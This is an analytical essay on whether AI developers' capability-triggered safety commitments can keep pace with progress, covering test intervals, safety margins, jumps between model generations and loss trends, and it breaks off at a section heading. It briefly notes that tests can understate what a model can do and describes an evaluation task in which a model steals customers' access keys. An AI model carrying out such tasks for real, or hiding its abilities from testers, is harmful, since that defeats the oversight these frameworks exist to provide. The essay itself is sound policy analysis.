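# Whether capability-triggered AI safety commitments can keep pace with rapid AI progress

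## How a capability trigger works and why timing decides whether it protects anyone

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises that if a future model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer will hold it back until specified safeguards are in place. Many of the leading AI companies have published such commitments since 2023, usually in a document called a frontier safety framework, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have started to build on them.

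A company might promise strong safeguards for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. For the promise to help anyone, the company has to find out that a model can do this, accept the finding, and get the safeguards working before someone with bad intentions gets hold of the model. Each step takes time, and meanwhile the company and its competitors keep training better models. If the safeguards are three months late, the promise protects nobody during those months.

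### What the promise contains

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked out the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he gives the form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment, development or both if necessary to have the mitigations in place in time. Without that clause, a developer whose mitigations weren't ready would be committed only to hurrying to finish them.

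In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person he has in mind has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a better than one-in-ten chance of succeeding with the model's help. The "then" is that the developer should not deploy the model, or even store it, unless determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it and terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Theft matters because anyone who holds a copy of the weights can train the refusals back out.

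Karnofsky calls the ability in the "if" a tripwire. Most companies call the level at which it demands stronger safeguards a capability threshold.

### What it means for a model to have an ability

Whether a model has an ability depends on how people made it and how they run it. The developer first pretrains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes what the model can do and how it behaves, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining, and developers typically alternate between it and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

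The trained weights are only part of a working system. Developers surround them with scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory, a way to make plans, and sometimes other copies of itself to work with. They also choose how much inference compute to use, meaning the computation a model performs while answering rather than during training. So-called reasoning systems use a lot of it, writing out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

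Effective compute is a common measure of training that accounts for better algorithms as well as the amount of computation, which on its own understates progress. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a training run that uses it with as much computation as before counts as twice as large. Early frameworks used effective compute to decide when the next round of tests was due.

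A capability trigger is hard to apply because a model's abilities depend on its weights, scaffolding and inference compute together, and a test examines only one combination. The same weights might fail at a task when the model has to answer at once but succeed when it has an hour and a web browser. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, and if they skimp on it they will underestimate the danger. The problem has grown because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains come increasingly from post-training and computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. There may be no single moment, such as the end of a training run, at which a dangerous ability arrives.

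### From ability to safeguard

The ability appears first, usually unnoticed. It may emerge during pretraining, during post-training, or months after release when someone writes better scaffolding.

Then a test has to detect the capability. In the weapons example, the ideal test would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and compare how many in each group produce and release the weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive. Most testing has instead relied on quick sets of questions that are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails the questions presumably cannot do the real task, but passing them does not show that it can.

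That arrangement worked well while models were failing the tests. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Next, someone has to decide what the results mean. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*, second update). Treating "cannot rule it out" as a yes is cautious and gets safeguards into place sooner, but it does little to persuade anybody else. More than nine months after Anthropic's decision, Karnofsky,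 who had by then worked at the company for a year, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomised trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to move governments.

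After the decision, engineers have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs), and tighten security around the weights. Then the developer can let people use the model.

Suppose a company tests its models every six months, needs a month to run and interpret the tests and another month to decide, and then takes eight months to build the safeguards. If a model already in public use gains the dangerous ability the day after a test, because of better scaffolding, the safeguards won't be ready for sixteen months. If the company releases a new model every four months, it will have released four more by then.

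The delay clause helps with only part of this. A company that honours it will withdraw the model at month eight, once it has decided that the model has crossed the threshold. The company then loses sales for the remaining eight months, but nobody is exposed to the risk. A promise to pause cannot shorten the first eight months, because nobody yet knows there is a reason to pause. Late detection therefore leaves people exposed even if the company keeps its word.

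The deadline also differs between safeguards. Refusals and classifiers have to work by the time outsiders can use the model, but security has to work as soon as the weights exist, because they can be stolen before release. Developers also often use models internally before any public release, and a model that automates research or has access to sensitive systems can do damage there too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rule in OpenAI's framework that a model at the "High" threshold needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model.

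Developers can act earlier by setting a warning level, a test result that calls for action before the model reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the warning level and the threshold is the safety margin, and it has to cover whatever the model could gain before the next test. Developers can also start building safeguards before any test result calls for action. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), speaking as METR's policy director, described this as the main practical use of the commitments, which give a firm a roadmap of the protections it will need by the time each ability arrives.

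### Who has made these promises

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, more than half of them dating from that year. The other nine companies were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Not all of the twelve policies in METR's tally amount to a full if-then commitment. All twelve described some safeguards for deployment, which are easier to promise, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The tally is also out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

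Several laws now rely on these documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington policy institute CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, discusses California's S.B. 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December) and Illinois's S.B. 315 (which had recently won approval). In the European Union, a Code of Practice spells out the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. All four call for large developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and take measures against those risks.

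The laws make companies' commitments more binding but leave companies to write them. S.B. 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer defines the thresholds. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The European code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to think one step ahead. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

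### The original hope, and how timing can defeat it

The people who designed if-then commitments wanted to prepare for grave risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology," as Karnofsky put it in 2024. The commitments appealed partly because people who disagreed about the future could sign the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year gets safeguards then, while someone who thinks they are decades off, or a fantasy, agrees to little more than running some tests. Painter made the same case, and added that when unfinished safeguards could delay the next model, executives stop seeing the teams that build them as a public relations expense.

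Halting was always meant to be the exception. In his 2026 retrospective, Karnofsky lists the goals as he saw them: to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. A long voluntary pause was not a core goal. Under METR's original proposal, a company that had exhausted the alternatives might in some circumstances continue scaling if other developers were pressing ahead dangerously. It would have to admit openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

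The delay clause makes a late safeguard only an inconvenience, but one of the design's architects never expected companies to rely on the clause for long. So the safeguards need to be more or less ready when the trigger fires, and the trigger needs to fire early. In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky already acknowledged most of what could go wrong with this.

If a new model is far more capable than its predecessor, it may pass both the warning level and the capability threshold between one test and the next, so the developer gets no advance notice. Karnofsky warned of "fast and hard-to-predict changes" and suggested that if they came within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain the risk.

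Further post-training, new scaffolding or more inference compute can also give a model abilities after the test that it did not show during it, so a result that was accurate at the time may no longer hold.

Any given level of capability also gets cheaper to produce over time, so developers who have made no safety commitments can reach it. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even when the stronger model's weights are private. Even if the first company fully keeps its commitment, it may protect the public only until another developer catches up.

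Finally, safeguards can be slow to build. A developer that has six months' warning and will accept a three-month delay has nine months to build one. If the safeguard takes two years, the commitment fails even though every test worked.

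## Test intervals and safety margins

The first frontier safety frameworks were meant to guarantee early notice. They set a numerical limit on how much a model could improve before the developer tested it again, and a safety margin larger than that limit.

### The first intervals

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It thought more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

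OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), called for staff to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or someone made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no numerical safety margin. It graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and asked the responsible team to report to the company's leaders every month.

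In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run "early warning evaluations" at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Each evaluation was to have a "pass" condition, a result showing that a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round.

If a company schedules tests by compute, they happen sooner when it scales up faster, but improvements that need hardly any computation, such as a better prompt or new scaffolding, don't trigger a test. Testing at fixed calendar intervals covers those improvements, though models can improve more between tests when progress is fast. Anthropic said in 2025 that it measured these low-compute gains in months because it had no better metric.

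The warning level was harder to set than the test interval. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that it expected would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to set up a working copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50% threshold to build in the safety margin. But checking whether that threshold provides a sixfold margin in compute would require knowing how scores on these tasks rise with compute and what score indicates real danger.

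### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a developer's best models improve at a steady rate of *g* doublings per month. The developer tests them every *T* months, takes *E* months to interpret the results, and takes *S* months to build the safeguards.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level on the day of a test, so nobody reacts. By the next test, capability has risen by *gT*. It rises by another *gE* while people argue about the results, and by *gS* while engineers build the safeguards. On top of that, the testers may have done a poor job of elicitation, so that the model was already better than its score by some amount *u*. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the safety margin *M* has to cover all of it:

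*M* ≥ *g*(*T* + *E* + *S*) + *u*

The margin is measured in doublings, so a margin of three means capability at the threshold is eight times the capability at the warning level.

METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes with 50% reliability, is a convenient scale for an example. It doesn't measure danger, but a doubling on it has a plain meaning. Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs one month to decide and needs twelve months to build the safeguards. With *u* set to zero for now, the total is nineteen months. The margin then has to cover about a 6.6-fold rise if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or about a 27-fold rise if it doubles every four. Both doubling times are in the range METR has estimated.

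Suppose the dangerous ability arrives when models can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. At the slower rate, the alarm has to go off when models can do 24-hour tasks. At the faster rate, it has to go off when they can do six-hour tasks, or three-hour tasks if poor elicitation hides one doubling.

A warning level that low can work as a signal to prepare, because starting to build a safeguard more than a year before anybody needs it just takes some engineers' time. But no company would agree to halt training more than a year early because a model can do an afternoon's work, so the level that triggers a halt has to be much closer to the point of danger.

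### Why the delay clause carries most of the weight

If the developer halts development as soon as it detects the warning, capability no longer rises while the engineers work, so *S* drops out of the formula. The margin then has to cover only seven months of growth, which at the faster rate reduces it from 27-fold to about 3.4-fold.

Testing more often reduces the required margin much less. A developer that tests every month instead of every six months, but continues development while it builds the safeguards, still needs a margin of about 11-fold. In this example, building the safeguards takes twelve of the nineteen months, and more frequent testing doesn't shorten that time.

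Anthropic's original numbers only make sense if it was prepared to pause. Dividing the sixfold margin by the fourfold interval leaves a factor of 1.5, which has to cover both the time for reading the results and any under-measurement. That leaves nothing for building safeguards. If everything went well, Anthropic planned to train a model that barely passed the warning test but was still slightly below the real threshold, then shelve it until the safeguards were ready. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to wait.

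A factor of 1.5 isn't much, even for that purpose. Suppose a company's last model scored just below the warning level, and its next training run will last three months and end with ten times that model's effective compute. If the company spends compute evenly, the run reaches the fourfold mark on about day 36 and the sixfold mark on about day 54. The testers have 18 days to finish, or training has to stop until they do. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for thorough testing and a decision. Under the 2023 version, if a model had already passed the threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

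Both companies have since made their promises to hold back conditional. For models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic's July 2026 policy commits the company to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, judge that it was not meaningfully adding to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

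There are sensible arguments for these conditions, since a pause by one company does little if the others carry on. But if the conditions for a delay are not met, *S* goes back into the formula and Anthropic would need the much larger margin. Anthropic stopped specifying the size of its margin in 2024.

OpenAI's Astra model gives a real value for *E*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) records that the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The 25 days between these dates are close to the month in the example, but they don't include the testing that first raised the suspicion.

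OpenAI acted on the preliminary finding before it was confirmed, requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Partly because of a separate security incident, it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Acting on a suspicion cuts *E* to almost nothing but leads to some false alarms. Smaller training runs continued, so growth slowed but didn't stop.

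### When one model jumps the whole margin

The formula treats progress as smooth, but a company's models arrive one at a time. Suppose the warning level is a time horizon of 10 hours and the threshold is 40 hours. If the company's current model reaches 8 hours and its next one reaches 48, no model scores between 10 and 40, and the first result above the warning level is already past the threshold.

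Testing the 8-hour model every week wouldn't have helped, because its score would have stayed at about 8 hours unless someone found a better way to use it. If a new model can improve on the last by more than the safety margin, testing finished models can't guarantee any advance warning, however often the tests are run.

Having one model land inside the margin is enough only if the company then stops developing new ones. If it keeps producing a new model every four months, three more arrive during the thirteen months of deciding and building, so the margin has to be wide enough for four jumps in a row. If each model only doubles the time horizon of the last, the margin has to be 16-fold.

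The remaining place to look for a warning is the training run itself, so Anthropic included mid-training tests in 2023. The company recognized that a half-trained model can look weaker than it will soon be, because the model hasn't had all of its fine-tuning and its performance may not rise steadily with compute. Anthropic therefore decided to do some fine-tuning before each test and rely on the safety margin to cover the rest of the gap.

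### How the numbers disappeared

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. This is a fair reason, but the longer interval also allows more growth between tests. At the four-month doubling rate, three extra months add three-quarters of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.7. By the formula, the change is a net gain if the better tests reduce under-measurement by more than that. It is hard to judge from outside whether they did.

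In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin. It still aspired to a precise figure, but it no longer thought the science of evaluations was mature enough to support one. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and to estimate informally how much the model might improve before the next round of testing.

The May 2025 version kept the fourfold trigger. Anthropic would first run automated tests, and would begin thorough testing only if these showed that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly, or if six months of post-training improvements had built up. If it then couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed. If a model was just below the threshold, the officer in charge could limit the next round of training to less than a fourfold increase. This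 shrinks *gT* when the remaining margin is small. It seems to me one of the better ideas in these documents. By 2026 the company had moved to risk reports every three to six months.

OpenAI now bases its test schedule on releases instead of training compute. Under its 2025 framework, it tests every frontier model that it plans to release, major changes to existing models, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. It also tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often and with less training. A trigger based on training compute might miss that kind of progress.

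OpenAI's automated tests now have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Unlike a warning level, which would be set lower, these scores leave no margin before the dangerous level. OpenAI partly makes up for this by starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to reach that level, without waiting for a formal finding.

Google DeepMind also dropped its figures in 2025, promised to test regularly, and began to call its warning level an alert threshold. It gave the developers' best reply to objections about dropping the figures, which is that it can test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up so much that the margin no longer looks adequate.

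That flexibility is worth having, but the company has to notice the change in time. The developer in the example set a 6.6-fold margin because capability was doubling every seven months. If the doubling time drops to four months, the margin lasts eleven months instead of nineteen, and the safeguards arrive eight months late. With a test every six months, the developer needs a year to collect three results, which is about the minimum for seeing that a trend has changed, and by then the margin is gone. Public benchmarks and staff who use the models every day would probably give an earlier hint. But once a model is inside the margin, the company can't widen it and can only stop or build the safeguards faster.

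Outside reviewers have found the frameworks weak on this subject. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. That would be its lowest score in the four areas. These scores measure written commitments, and a company might test more carefully than its framework requires.

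Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The same reasoning counts against waiting for a jump in ability before testing thoroughly. A rule that calls for thorough tests once a model is "notably more capable" depends on simpler tests to detect the jump. If the simpler tests don't cover the ability that improved, the thorough ones won't begin until the six months are up. A fixed schedule is cruder, but it ensures thorough tests even when nobody has noticed an improvement.

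### Karnofsky's tripwires

All of this assumes the developer has put the threshold in the right place and can tell when a model reaches it. When Karnofsky (2024) wrote *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed five criteria for a tripwire capability. It should be connected to a plausible threat, the potential damage should run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the safeguards should be hard to put in place. The capability should also be described specifically enough to help people design tests for it, and it should be something that might arrive fairly soon.

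This produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on how to produce and release one, and helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern hacking, where a model might greatly strengthen a moderately resourced state's cyber operations or speed up the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. The last two are a large drop in the cost of professional persuasion and the automation of AI research.

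The criterion about safeguards matters most for timing. Karnofsky leaves out risks that a developer can deal with quickly and cheaply, because the developer might as well do so as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. This leaves the hard cases, such as getting models to refuse reliably under pressure or protecting the weights from a determined thief. If-then commitments therefore apply mainly where *S* is large and the formula requires the widest margin or the firmest promise to stop.

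Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. For the first tripwire, a model might have to coach an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still not be dangerous in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so it should assume that the model probably was dangerous and act accordingly. He saw these tests partly as a backstop in case capabilities advanced rapidly.

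I doubt that limit evals can do that job by themselves. A test so close to the real thing is unlikely to understate a model's capabilities by much, but it is slow. If it takes six months instead of one, at the four-month doubling rate the developer's newest models will have improved by a further factor of 2.4 before the result arrives. Limit evals look more useful in the other role that Karnofsky gave them, as a target for designing cheaper tests. When a model passes one of these cheaper tests, the developer is warned but still doesn't know how many doublings remain before the tripwire.

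## How large the jumps between model generations are

A developer can allow for a fast trend by widening its safety margin in proportion, but a model well ahead of the trend gives the developer less warning than it planned for.

A discontinuity is easiest to define in units of time. Take a new model's gain over the best earlier model, divide it by the rate at which scores had been rising, and subtract the time that passed between the two models:

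*J* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / *r* − *t*

Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model arrives six months after the last one and scores 15 points higher. That is 18 months of progress in six, so *J* is twelve months, and the developer has a year less warning than it planned for. If every later model also adds 15 points in six months, the trend has steepened to 30 points a year, and those models aren't discontinuities. With only one or two models to go by, nobody can tell a jump from the start of a steeper trend.

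The size of a jump also depends on which models count as predecessors. A company that trains several internal versions between releases sees smaller steps than the public does.

### Three ways to score a model

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating benchmarks much as examiners treat exam questions. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics problems, in which a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, and *a* measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

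The main weakness of an index like this is that models eventually approach the maximum score on its benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Near-perfect scores give only a minimum estimate of a model's ability. Results also depend on which benchmarks an index includes. On a different composite, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the same model 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

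METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time skilled people take to do the same tasks. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. But the tasks are mostly software work, which companies have put great effort into making their models better at. Measuring the horizon at a 50% success rate is also a convention, and a model's horizon at 80% is shorter and may not grow at the same rate.

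Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a measurement of the network before post-training. Researchers show the model a text it has not seen, and at each point record the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, that token adds −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, to the sum. A loss of 0.92 therefore means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%. (The average here is geometric.)

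Loss doesn't hit a ceiling the way a benchmark does, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for loss as a measure that developers could share, and published OpenAI's own figures as a start. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

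That omission is large. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The fuller figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores are on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
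|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is a much less capable model, so someone tracking only text-prediction loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning systems.

Loss figures for different companies' models can't be compared directly. Anthropic's latest figures are around 0.23 and OpenAI's are around 0.75 because each company uses its own test data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

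### Recent models, measured in months

Anthropic's figures are enough to calculate *J* for some current models. They cover two released models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and three internal models that the company has dated only by month.

For comparison, the best Epoch score rose from 132.3 in May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 154.0 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), or about 15 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum notes that rework METR's graph of Anthropic's scores, uses 29 points a year for a more recent trend. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year.

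| Step | Time passed | AECI gain | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 29 points a year | Fall in loss | Months at 0.020 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) to Fable 5.1 (August) | about 2 months | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| Internal, August to September | about 1 month | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 4.1 |
| Internal, September to November | about 2 months | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.006 | 3.5 |

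All three steps came roughly two to four months ahead of the 2024–25 trend. Against the steeper trend, two were almost exactly on time and the third was about six weeks early, which is within the error of dates given only to the month. These models look like a fast trend rather than a series of discontinuities. However, the steeper trend is partly based on the same models, so we should expect a close fit.

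A jump may still have happened slightly earlier. dprkay favors the explanation that scores jumped when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos family and then grew about 1.6 times as fast as before, which fits the data points well. METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change in slope, but not a jump followed by faster growth.

The full version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning system, is a stronger example of a real jump. In December 2024 it scored 142.3 on ECI, 5.9 points above the previous best, set by o1-mini three months earlier. Scores had been rising by about 8 points a year until that spring, so o1 made nearly nine months of progress in three. But Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models allow a gap of about 2 to 13 points, or three to nineteen months of progress at the old rate.

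The length of time a model stays in the lead can be a misleading measure of how large a jump it made. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release, longer than any model since, while o1 led for a little over three months. But GPT-4 scored only about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, close to the gain expected from the trend. Slow competitors contributed as much to GPT-4's long lead as the size of the jump did.

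### When the trend itself got steeper

Epoch found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster that October.

Epoch tested this more carefully in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, including a straight line, a line with one bend and a curve that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted later models from earlier ones. On ECI, time horizon and the mathematics index, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't settle on an exact rate.

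The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would have been hard to detect. Epoch warns that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Skills relevant to biological weapons may not have accelerated in the same way.

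METR's own estimate has moved further. It first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. In early 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, it estimated a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 (a factor of 8 a year) and about three months for models from 2025 alone (a factor of 16).

These industry averages can hide each company's own trend. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, that year's speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and AI-assisted research isn't needed to explain either speed-up. If so, a developer that based its margin on the industry trend in 2025 could have found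 its own models improving faster than the margin allowed for.

### What "twice as fast" means without a natural unit

None of the three scales has a natural unit. A 20-point gap on ECI equals the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 under the statistical model chosen for the index, but the next 20 points may not represent an equal gain in capability. Epoch AI says, in comparing the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, that no single objective measure of long-term improvement exists.

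Counting a jump in months of progress helps, because a month is the same length on every scale, but the same data and the same definition of a jump can still give different answers depending on how progress is measured. Suppose the best time horizon rose from one hour to two over the past year, and a new model reaches eight. The new model's gain is two doublings, compared with one last year, so it equals two years of progress at last year's rate. Measured in hours, the gain is six, compared with one last year, so it equals six years of progress.

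Epoch takes the logarithm of time horizons because the trend is then roughly straight, which makes it easier to extrapolate. That is a good reason for a forecaster, but it has no bearing on danger. For a safety margin, the scale matters only as far as it helps predict when a model will cross the threshold.

Loss has a similar problem. It falls towards a floor, because part of any text is unpredictable, and each further reduction tends to need a larger multiple of effective compute. A given drop therefore represents more progress when the loss is already low. This affects how to interpret the sharpest acceleration on record, which is in OpenAI's loss.

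### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki's post gives the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text taken from OpenAI's codebase and kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 at predicting text, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with an unreleased model from November.

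In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

If anything, the ratio understates the change in effective compute. Suppose the lowest achievable loss on this text were 0.5. In the slow years the loss was around 0.90, so a fall of 0.022 a year removed about 5.5% of the avoidable loss annually. In 2026 the loss has averaged about 0.82, so a fall of 0.156 a year removes about 49%. On that assumption, the speed-up is nearly ninefold.

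General capability sped up much less. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on ECI in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version eleven months later. If the two scales roughly match, as they do for o1 and GPT-4.5, that is about 27 points a year, less than twice the earlier rate. The speedup was smaller because reinforcement learning had kept capability rising while the loss stayed flat.

### Why the loss might have fallen so fast

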